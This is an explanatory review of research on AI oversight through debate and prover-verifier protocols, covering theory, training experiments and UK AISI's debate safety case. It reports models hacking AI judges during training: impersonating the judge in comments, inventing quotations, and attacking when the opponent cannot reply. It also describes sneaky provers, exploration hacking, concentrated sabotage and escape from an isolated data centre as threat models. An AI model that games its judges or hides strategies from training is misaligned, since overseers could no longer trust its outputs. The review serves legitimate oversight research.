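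Guan and colleagues prove that rewinding a single prover gives a verifier the same power as questioning two provers who can't communicate, but converting from one to the other can weaken the guarantee against false claims. If a rewinding verifier asks 100 questions and accepts false claims at most a third of the time, their bound guarantees only that the two-prover version accepts them at most 99.3% of the time. The rewound model in effect serves as its own second prover, but unlike a debate opponent, it has no incentive to expose a lie.

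### The image test

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a task adapted from the 2018 debate experiment, in which the judge saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. For the oracle, they trained a classifier that guesses the digit from six pixels and is right for 59.4% of random selections. Their program queries the oracle on many random selections from the same image and accepts a digit if more than half of the guesses agree on it.

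The experiments used 50 images and programs with 2^8 to 2^26 (about 67 million) oracle queries. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries across these sizes, with an error probability below one in a trillion, a figure that comes from the proof and not from attempts to cheat. The number of queries hardly changed because the median robustness stayed near 31%, so a random sample misses the false answers at most 69% of the time, and the chance of 76 misses in a row is at most about one in two trillion.

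The saving in computing time was smaller. The verifier was faster than direct evaluation only above about seven million queries, and took 12% as long at the largest size. The prover took about 60 times as long as running the program. However, the team had computed the classifier's guesses in advance, so each oracle query was only a table lookup. With a person or a large model as the oracle, queries would take up most of the time, and the verifier would be faster than direct evaluation on much smaller programs.

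Guan and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. They picked images whose smallest programs had a robustness of at least one eighth, so the results don't show how often the condition holds. They also chose the pixels at random, whereas in the debate experiment the debaters chose them. The verifier could have estimated a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many guesses herself. A prover becomes useful when a program processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the test programs did neither. The resource estimates also leave out saving and restoring the prover. The protocol restores the prover before every question, which for a large model means copying its state each time.

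### Oversight without seeing the data

Checking an AI system's output can expose confidential data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) considers a company that has used AI to design a drug and is looking for a partner. The partner wants evidence that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests. The company wants to keep the molecule's structure secret, but anyone with a sample could work it out. A zero-knowledge proof would solve this problem, because it convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else.

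Chiesa and colleagues prove that such proofs are impossible in general when the claim depends on an oracle, even if the verifier may run for longer than the computation takes. For example, a table could list the results of 20 tests on each of 2^20 (about a million) possible molecules, with every result decided by a coin flip. Each molecule then has a one in 2^20 chance of passing all 20 tests, so there is a 37% chance that none passes them all.

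Suppose no molecule passes every test. A dishonest company picks one at random, pretends that it passed, and otherwise acts as an honest company would. The partner has to reject this claim. But if that molecule really had passed, an honest company would have sent the same messages, and the partner would have to accept. The partner can tell the two cases apart only by testing the molecule, which requires knowing its structure. Any protocol that reliably catches the lie therefore reveals the structure to the partner.

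Debate adds a second prover, which can reduce the judge's work where a single prover can't, but it doesn't make this kind of privacy possible. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the judge. If only Alice knows it, Bob and the judge together are in the same position as the partner, so the proof applies to them.

The obstacle disappears if the laboratory signs its results. A digital signature lets anyone with the laboratory's public key confirm that a result is genuine. The company has its molecule tested, keeps the signed results, and uses a standard zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds genuine results for a molecule that passed every test. The partner queries the laboratory only for its public key. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every computation with an oracle, robust or not, if a standard kind of hash function exists. Because verification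 is also fast, they propose signed oracles as an alternative to debate and to robustness, even where privacy doesn't matter.

Signed oracles are less useful when the oracle is a person. The verifier asks almost no questions, but the prover needs a signed answer to every question in the computation, and the person has to supply them all. In debate, and in the protocols for robust computations, a model can predict most of the answers and people check only a few. Signed oracles make more sense when the oracle is a database, or another model that runs on trusted hardware. The signer also sees the confidential data, and everyone has to trust it to keep the data private and to sign only genuine answers.

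### The assumptions compared with those of debate

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models with equal abilities, proper incentives to debate, and one model that tells the truth. The last point is a little unfair to debate's inventors, who hoped competition would make honesty the winning strategy and did not assume that either model was honest. But the approaches do differ when training fails. The judge in a debate may accept a lie if the opponent is too weak or has learned not to object. With a single prover, the verifier rejects an incompetent model's proofs, so the developer loses useful answers but doesn't accept false ones.

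The table compares the main protocols. The middle column counts only the questions that the verifier puts to the oracle.

| Protocol | Verifier's oracle queries | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, exact judgement | At most 1 | An honest debater can find the false step |
| Prover-estimator debate | 1 | The argument is stable, and the estimator is about as capable as the prover |
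| Chen and colleagues, robust computation | About 1/ε (44 in the example) | The computation is robust, and the prover can't break the cryptography |
| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | 1 | The oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and the prover can't break the cryptography |
| Guan and colleagues, rewinding | About 1/ε | The computation is robust, and the verifier can restore the prover completely |
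| Chiesa and colleagues, signed oracle | 1, for the public key | The signer is trustworthy and answers every question, and the prover can't break the cryptography |

Debate still needs far less human judgement than any alternative when the computation is fragile and has a human oracle, as in the contract example. If the computation is robust, a developer can do without an opponent and use a few dozen human judgements instead of one, which seems worthwhile if she doubts that the opponent will object.

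Like doubly-efficient debate, the single-prover protocols don't help with arguments too long to write out. They treat the oracle as a fixed function, although two people may answer the same question differently. The verifier also has to know which program she wants the prover to run. Chen and colleagues leave open the case where nobody can describe how to do the task, which may include much of the work people most want to hand over to AI.

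### Money from the institute

UK AISI's Alignment Project helped fund the work of Chen and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues. One of their papers is called *How to Avoid Debate*, and UK AISI's chief scientist until 2026 was one of debate's inventors. This is good evidence that UK AISI did not require grantees to favor debate.

The acknowledgement is weaker evidence that the institute would welcome any result. It doesn't show what the applicants proposed, and a funder can't know in advance what theorists will prove. The institute also had little to lose from the findings, and less than a company with a product built on debate would have had. The institute wants an oversight method that works, and its own researchers had written openly about debate's weaknesses, so funding an alternative made sense.

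The institute's money could also have influenced which questions the researchers asked, since both papers adopt its requirement that proofs relativize. But Guan was already working on relativization in May 2024 for reasons that came from cryptography, a year before Irving and Marshall published their post about it, so the institute can't have created that interest. Its grant may have helped direct it towards AI.

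None of this work depended on access to a company's unreleased models. Guan and colleagues trained a small classifier. They used generative AI tools to write much of their code and draft parts of the paper, but they report that they developed the theory themselves. At least five theoretical works in 2026 had no author at OpenAI, Google or UK AISI, including the paper on zero knowledge, which was written by researchers at MIT and the Swiss university EPFL.

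## Experiments on debate and prover-verifier games

The theorems about debate assume that real judges decide well enough and that training leads models to the honest strategy. Experiments can test both assumptions, but before 2026 researchers mostly tested the judges.

### Experiments before 2025

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, as Quanta Magazine notes, so Irving and colleagues at OpenAI used pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters who could see the whole picture each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels chosen by the debaters. This fits the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the debaters could reveal only real pixels, so they could hide evidence but not invent it.

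In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic tested a simpler arrangement, in which people worked with a single chat assistant on exam questions outside their expertise and on stories they had too little time to read. The assistant made many mistakes, but people working with it did better than either the assistant or people alone. Because the assistant wasn't trying to win an argument, the study gives little evidence about whether a judge can resist a model trained to persuade.

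Researchers at New York University tested debate between people on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. Debates of one or two turns did not help judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tried longer debates in which the debaters could read the story but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge can ask questions. Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

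Khan, Hughes and colleagues, from University College London, Anthropic and elsewhere, got better results from models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using the same hidden stories. AI judges' accuracy rose from 48% without help to 76% with debate, and human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88%. The researchers also made debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge model rated highest. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, as one would expect if competition favours the truth.

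However, much of this may be because the judge couldn't see the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of the gain probably came from finding evidence for the judge. The theory is about a different problem, in which the judge can see everything but can't work out what follows from it.

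In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones about mathematics, code, logic, images and texts the judges couldn't see. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge, on every kind of task when the adviser had to defend a randomly assigned answer. But it consistently beat having judges answer without help only when they couldn't see the text.

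None of these experiments trained the debaters by reinforcement learning, though researchers had begun to work on training. In 2023, Anthropic described training debaters through self-play, with a judge trained on questions with known answers. The debates ran as a single conversation, without the tree of subclaims that the theory uses. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael at New York University trained debaters, again using stories hidden from the judge. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but not as consultants did.

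In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that this study also fixed a flaw in an earlier comparison, in which the AI judge had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Arnesen's team trained a better-calibrated judge, and debate still did better than consultancy.

### How OpenAI trained a model to be checkable

OpenAI's main experiment on prover-verifier games addressed a problem with ordinary training, which is that rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model this way on grade-school mathematics. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem several times, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. According to OpenAI's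 *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained a large prover against a small verifier that had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Both came from the GPT-4 family. Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training examples include solutions from provers in earlier rounds.
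2. The prover plays one of two roles, depending on its prompt. As a "helpful" prover, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

Both models then return to their original weights. Only the verifier's training examples change from one round to the next, so each new verifier trains on tricks that fooled the previous one.

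Kirchner and colleagues study a game of this kind in which the verifier commits first. They prove that, if the provers can be any deterministic functions, the game has an equilibrium exactly when a perfect verifier and helpful prover exist. The theorem also requires that a prover always receive a higher reward for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't.

The reward that worked best breaks this rule. Suppose the verifier scores a solution 0.8 above the average for that problem. A helpful prover gets 0.8 if the solution is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong, and the sneaky prover gets the reverse. But any solution that scores below average gets −1, so a helpful prover does worse with a correct, unconvincing solution than with a wrong, convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theorem, and training went less well. They suspect the two roles drifted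 into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to find errors.

With the better reward, the verifiers became harder to fool when Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with separately trained sneaky provers. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. Against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the first round. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover.

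Contractors, who had no part in the training, also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds, and by the end its solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model. The contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose flaws had become subtler. The evidence for this decline comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

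OpenAI reports that the method improved accuracy about half as much as training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues think some of this loss may be avoidable, because the prover had to reason and explain itself in the same text. A developer could instead let one model solve the problem and train another to write up the solution.

The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that text a weak model can check is also easier for people to check. But it used known answers throughout training, and the contractors struggled partly because of the time limit, since most adults can check grade-school mathematics in a few minutes. With work beyond human ability, there would be no known answers to train on, and the difficulty of checking would not come from a time limit. The project belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company dissolved two months before publishing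 the paper.

### Training with debate in 2026

Google DeepMind came closer to the original proposal in August 2026. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts serve as rewards. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

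In the baseline, Alice solves a problem and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In the debate version, Bob criticises her solution before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. One model plays both Alice and Bob and learns from both roles.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. She wrote comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. She also declared problems flawed and used authoritative language. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell.

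With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. Her peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model rewarded using the correct answers. The stability matters more than the small gain over the baseline, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Other changes, such as asking Alice for numbered steps or showing the judge two solutions at once, did worse than the baseline.

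Bob learned to fool the judge too. In early tests without a word limit, he wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited his critiques to 50 to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues believe that debate training leads players to hack the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to under 50 words, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made up for some of the judge's weakness.

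This result fits poorly with the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Alice still gave more correct answers, so the training achieved its main purpose, but Bob didn't become honest. In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the truth. He improved only slowly, although he could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when that was his only task. A model that can identify the right verdict may therefore still have trouble persuading a weak judge of it.

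The experiment addresses Lechner and colleagues' complaint that debate theory ignores learning, but its debate is much simpler than those in the theorems. Bob gives one critique of a whole solution, and nobody divides the argument into subclaims. The judge must also decide whether the final answer is correct, which may require solving the problem again even after Bob has found a real mistake. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge only has to check one disputed step.

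Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment outside the large companies. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, on easier mathematics problems. Its solutions became more accurate, but its critic increasingly persuaded a weaker judge to reject correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

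Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve and judge most of these problems, and they think this led Wells's team to limit the model's reasoning artificially. They see their own harder problems and stronger models as a more realistic test. That is reasonable, but critics learned to exploit judges in both experiments. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which used open-weight models and grade-school problems, likewise found that untrained AI judges of mathematics were easy to exploit through reinforcement learning.

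### Whether the opponent has to learn

In the 2018 proposal, both debaters learn. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), from a new research group called Arcadia Alignment, tested whether the second debater needs to learn. Simon Marshall and Jacob Pfau, who had both worked on debate at UK AISI, took part.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A judge model scored the resulting debates. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if, for example, the proposer chose the best of ten solutions and the critic chose the most damaging of ten critiques. This imitates some of the pressure of training without changing any model's weights, but it can't produce a strategy that the original model would never have tried.

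On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy, but adding a critic reversed this effect. Making the critic choose its most damaging critiques brought no clear further gain. Adding a reply improved accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs.

In preliminary results from Google DeepMind, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that critics not trained alongside the proposer did no better than having no critic, and concluded that training both was essential. The two findings could both be right. A fixed critic may be enough until the proposer learns to get past it, which may take more optimization than choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions. Arcadia Alignment suggests a similar explanation and says its results don't settle whether training the critic helps.

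Elasky and colleagues, mostly at the small organisation Palaestra Research, asked when a critic helps. They tested five pairs of models on programming and visual puzzles, without training them. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three pairs, compared with a consultant that defended its own solution. The improvement was about 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The judge approved fewer wrong answers than with the consultant and rejected about as many right ones.

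In these three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked much less of the work once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. The theorems assume that the judge examines the disputed step, but an AI judge may instead accept what it is told. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

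### People as judges

These methods are meant to help people supervise AI, so experiments with only AI judges leave out an important part of the problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 human judges. The researchers worked mainly at universities and public research institutes in Argentina and Europe. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true. One debate, for example, was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. The team arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

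The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not improve after consultancy. It is encouraging that judges in the debates changed their minds in the right direction more often than in the wrong one. But random guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% accuracy would still make a very noisy training signal. Accuracy also rose from 50.6% to 58.4% on related questions that the debaters hadn't discussed. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit extends to questions outside the debate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

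A vote weighted by the judges' answers and confidence did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance.

This tested how human prejudice affects a verdict, a question the theory mostly leaves aside. The debaters were told to argue for assigned positions but were not trained to exploit the judges. A model trained on thousands of human verdicts might learn which false beliefs are easiest to encourage.

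### The test of prover-estimator debate

Far fewer experiments have tested prover-estimator debate. Hannah Guan and Charles Hou, students at Harvard, describe their experiment in *When Debate Fails* (2026) as the first complete test with trained language models. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and questions from QuALITY. They trained the estimator at every step and the prover at every fifth, in line with the theorists' advice to update the estimator more often.

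Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative or near zero, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about one half.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure reflects a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and reinforcement learning, and that scale alone doesn't explain it. This is hard to accept because, by their own account, the models were small, the debates shallow and the rewards noisy. They also trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, whereas the theorem's estimator tries to minimise the prover's reward. The prover couldn't write relevant subclaims, so the experiment can't show whether a capable prover would become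 honest.

They did not test obfuscated arguments either, and neither did the other training experiments of 2026, although human debaters at OpenAI had run into the problem in 2019. A useful test would need questions with long arguments and hidden flaws, debaters able to construct those arguments, and a way for the experimenters to know the right answers. The stability condition is also untested, because nobody in these experiments measured how often answers have stable arguments.

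### What the experiments needed from companies

The table shows where the researchers worked and what access their experiments required. "Public access" includes paid access to a company's models and access to models whose weights anyone can download.

| Experiment | Researchers' employers | Models or participants | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | OpenAI | Small image classifier | Ordinary computing |
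| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | Anthropic | People with a chat assistant | Company's unreleased assistant |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | New York University | Human debaters, GPT-4 | Public access |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | University College London, Anthropic and others | Several language models, human judges | Public access |
| Google DeepMind's comparison, 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemini and other models | Mostly public access |
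| Kirchner and colleagues, 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4-family models of several sizes | Company models and training |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | New York University | Fine-tuned Llama | Public access |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Company model, data and training method |
| Wells and colleagues, 2026 | MATS, a research training programme | Qwen, Llama | Public access |
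| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | Arcadia Alignment and collaborators | Claude Sonnet 4.6, open-weight judges | Public access |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Palaestra Research, independent | Qwen, gpt-oss, Gemini, Claude | Public access |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Mostly universities and public institutes | Claude Opus 4.5, human judges | Public access |
| Guan and Hou, 2026 | Harvard | Llama | Public access |

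Only three of these thirteen experiments needed a company's private models, and two of those three involved training them, so the claim that oversight research had to be done inside companies is much too broad. New York University studied debate using human debaters before models could debate well, and by 2026 outsiders could run debates between models stronger than the one Google DeepMind had trained.

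The claim is more plausible for training. In 2024, an outside group could not have trained a series of GPT-4-family models of different sizes against one another, and Guan and Hou's results suggest that smaller models can be a poor substitute. But Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model through a commercial service and estimated that a run of 100 steps cost about $250. A university group could afford that, although repeated runs and larger models would quickly raise the cost.

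Experiments can be expensive even without training. Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 on Claude for each question, or about $14,000 for the 28 questions in its main experiment if they all cost the same. To save money, it turned off the model's private reasoning, which made the critics worse at finding real flaws before they began to write. It also used only open-weight judges, because it needed exact probabilities and couldn't get smooth scores cheaply from companies' models. Palaestra's post *When does debate help a weak judge?* acknowledges funding from Coefficient Giving and donated model access from the AI company Thinking Machines. Such groups can choose their own research questions, but they depend on what companies are willing to sell or donate.

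Company access also makes results harder to check. The model, problems and training algorithm in Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment were private, so outsiders can only attempt something similar. Wells and colleagues got a less favourable result with a similar method, and nobody outside the company can determine how much of the difference came from the model, the problems or the limits on Bob's critiques. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, published their data and code.

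The company's researchers were nevertheless frank about the method's weaknesses, including how easily Bob hacked the judge. Their work also combined theory and experiment, since Jonah Brown-Cohen, who had helped prove the main theorems, was a co-author. He would have struggled to test debate on such a model at a university.

Company researchers had access to the models and computing power, but their published training experiments used short exchanges about mathematics with known answers, much as the outside experiments did. They did not test obfuscated arguments or stability, the questions that matter most to the recent theory, so a lack of access can't be the whole reason these questions remained untested.

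## What research agendas, safety plans and grants show

In May 2025, UK AISI's alignment team published a research agenda along with its safety case for debate. In the agenda, the team asked other researchers to run experiments on obfuscated arguments and stability, which were still missing in 2026. A grant programme followed in July 2025. These documents show fairly clearly what the institute wanted from the theory of oversight, but AI companies have published less about what they want from it.

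### From a safety case to a list of problems

The team started from the view that no known technical method would reliably keep AI systems safe once they matched people at most intellectual work. It also thought alignment researchers were coordinating badly and tended to pick problems that were mathematically appealing or easy to test. It was hard to see which problems mattered most, because the value of one result often depends on what others are working on.

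The team proposed to deal with this in four steps:

1. Take a proposed method, such as debate, and sketch the safety case that a developer would write if the method worked.
2. Find the claims in the sketch that nobody can yet support.
3. Turn these gaps into problems that specialists in an existing field, such as complexity theory, can work on without knowing the whole plan.
4. Look for specialists who aren't working on alignment and pay them to solve the problems.

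One such problem is how to find "bad contexts", circumstances in which a model would answer differently than it does in training. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks can work on this without learning anything about debate, while debate theorists design protocols assuming that somebody will solve it.

The team chose to begin with honesty because a dishonest system could hide whatever its developers most need to know. It also chose to look for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training process will give a system a certain property, given enough resources such as good human data and training time. The team thought that experiments on current models were too weak as evidence about future ones, and that fully verifying a real system mathematically was probably out of reach. An asymptotic guarantee is a compromise between the two, but it still needs separate evidence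 that real training gets close to the result in the proof.

The team admitted that debate did not yet have such a guarantee. It wrote that theory "expects debate (and other scalable oversight methods) will not converge to approximate honesty", because of obfuscated arguments. Even a successful proof would allow a small fraction of errors. Errors on a random 1% of questions may be tolerable, but a capable model might answer every routine question correctly and concentrate its errors on questions about its own safety.

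The agenda ends with seven experimental problems and seven theoretical ones. By a rough count, five of the theoretical problems are about improving debate. One is to find a way to turn unstable arguments into stable ones. Another starts from the idea that accidental mistakes do less damage than deliberate ones, so a protocol that only had to prevent deliberate mistakes might need a weaker form of stability.

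The other two theoretical problems would matter even if debate failed. In one, a model has a huge number of acceptable ways to write a program and picks one that leaves a security hole or carries a hidden message. The team wanted an algorithm that would choose among the acceptable answers randomly enough to prevent this. Holland and colleagues later studied a similar problem in debate.

One commenter on the agenda didn't expect debate to work but was glad that thinking about it had produced problems that were useful more widely. The team replied that it was important for some of the ideas not to depend on debate. It also estimated that there were enough existing problems, in debate and other research programmes, for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment. The institute therefore wanted theory to produce problems it could hand to people outside the field, as well as a proof that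 debate works.

### The debate safety case, claim by claim

Most of these problems came from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues. They imagined an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research, and asked how the company could argue that the model wouldn't sabotage the work, for example by faking results.

The company runs two copies of the model. One answers researchers' questions and can't run code. The other works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and does one or two weeks' worth of human work in that time. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The sketch excludes questions that depend on value judgements. The company trains the model through debate, and the sketch uses prover-estimator debate as its example.

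To show that this is safe, the company has to defend four claims.

The first is that training has taught the model to play the debate game nearly as well as possible. Theorists can help by proving that good strategies exist for debaters with realistic computing power, but they can't yet show that training would find those strategies. Buhl and colleagues cite a result that computers can quickly find the equilibrium of a similar kind of game if all its moves fit in a table, but concede that debate isn't such a game.

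Buhl and colleagues worry most here about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, Bob might know a good counterargument that he would prefer people not to learn about. If he never uses it, training never rewards it, and the results look the same as if he had played his best. One possible test is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she hadn't been holding back. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will also need new methods for looking inside the model, and they call the lack of any reliable safeguard a major gap.

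The second claim is that a model that plays this well gives mostly correct answers. If the work is beyond human ability, nobody can check this against an answer key. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary process, M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on every path through them. M would take far too much computation to run. The company needs a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and reasons to think M's answers are true.

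Theorists need to produce the proof, and obfuscated arguments are the main obstacle. The safety case sketch relied on a proof for prover-estimator debate that was not yet public and turned out to contain an error. A safety case that relies on a theorem therefore also needs evidence that someone has checked it.

M could go wrong in several ways. A true claim may have no step-by-step argument to support it, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project won't work. A debater may also argue convincingly for a false claim by using the same word in different senses in different subclaims, as with "iceberg" in OpenAI's human debates. Prover-estimator debate has no equivalent of cross-examination to prevent this. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol can combine the two.

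People may also judge badly. Random mistakes should even out over training, but biases that people share won't. The company could test judges on mathematics, where it knows the right answers, but people who judge mathematics well may do worse on questions with no answer key. And since the judge in the sketch is a model that imitates people, it could misrepresent them on purpose, perhaps to help the model it is judging. Buhl and colleagues expect human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They also left the evidence for stability blank.

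The third claim is that the error rate stays low after deployment. The company goes on judging the model's answers and actions by debate and retrains the model at regular intervals, so that the pressure to be accurate doesn't stop when training does. The argument uses a bound on the total harm compared with a fully aligned system. If ρ is the most harm that one decision can do, k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, T is the total number of decisions and ε is the share of errors that debate fails to prevent, the bound is on the order of

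ρk√T + ρεT.

Dividing by T gives the average harm per decision, ρk/√T + ρε. The first term shrinks as the model makes more decisions. Ignoring constants, with k = 100 it falls to 1% of ρ after 100 million decisions. The second term doesn't depend on the number of decisions, so if debate leaves an error rate of 1%, the average harm could stay at 1% of ρ however long the company keeps retraining. The method is therefore acceptable only where a single decision can't do much damage.

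The fourth claim is that the company has chosen such a setting. Buhl and colleagues assume that the model uses every error as harmfully as it can, and argue that successful sabotage would still take more bad actions than the model can get away with in one run. As an extra check, a version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

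A low average error rate is not enough to support this claim. Suppose that the model takes 1,000 actions in a run, that it errs in one action in a thousand on average, and that sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But a model with harmful goals can have the same average error rate if it behaves perfectly in nine runs out of ten and commits all ten bad actions in the other. So the company would need a limit on errors within each run, or some way to stop the model from concentrating them. Resetting the data centre doesn't help, because it only prevents errors from building up across runs.

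The table separates what theorists could prove from what would have to come from observing training or deployment.

| Claim | What theory could support | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has found nearly the best play | Good strategies exist for debaters with realistic computing power | Training has converged, and the model has not avoided better strategies |
| Nearly the best play gives mostly correct answers | Debate gives nearly the same answers as M | Judges have no large shared biases, and real questions have stable arguments |
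| The error rate stays low in use | Regular retraining limits the total harm | The company retrains often enough and updates every copy |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | The number of bad actions follows from the error rate | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and the data centre is properly sealed and reset |

Theory could contribute to all four claims, but theory alone could not establish any of them. Buhl and colleagues believed theirs was the first safety case sketch to use theory about training as its central evidence, but concluded that nobody could make a strong argument from the sketch with current techniques. The third and fourth claims fail for uses in which one error could be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues still thought the sketch worthwhile, partly because a company might use an early system under these restrictions to do alignment research before it built anything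 more dangerous.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally. In industries where failures kill people, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The paper argues that alignment researchers have borrowed the term but mostly use it to justify a system already built. The criticism is only partly fair to the debate sketch, which UK AISI used to plan research years before anyone could build the system it describes. But Buhl and colleagues did start from a favoured method and work towards the hazards. They identified three ways the isolated copy could cause harm (sabotaged research, malicious code and escape from the data centre) and worked out the argument for only the first.

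### Company safety plans

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long technical plan by Rohin Shah and colleagues. One of its main defences against misaligned models is "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. The plan discusses debate as one way to do this. Buhl and colleagues note that their own sketch depends on a kind of guarantee that the plan calls "incentives" arguments. The company's researchers and the institute's were thus thinking along similar lines, which isn't surprising, since some of them had worked together and were still writing papers together.

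Unlike a technical plan, which describes what a company's researchers would like to do, a safety framework sets out what the company says it will do before it deploys a dangerous model. According to Buhl and colleagues, Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar commitments.

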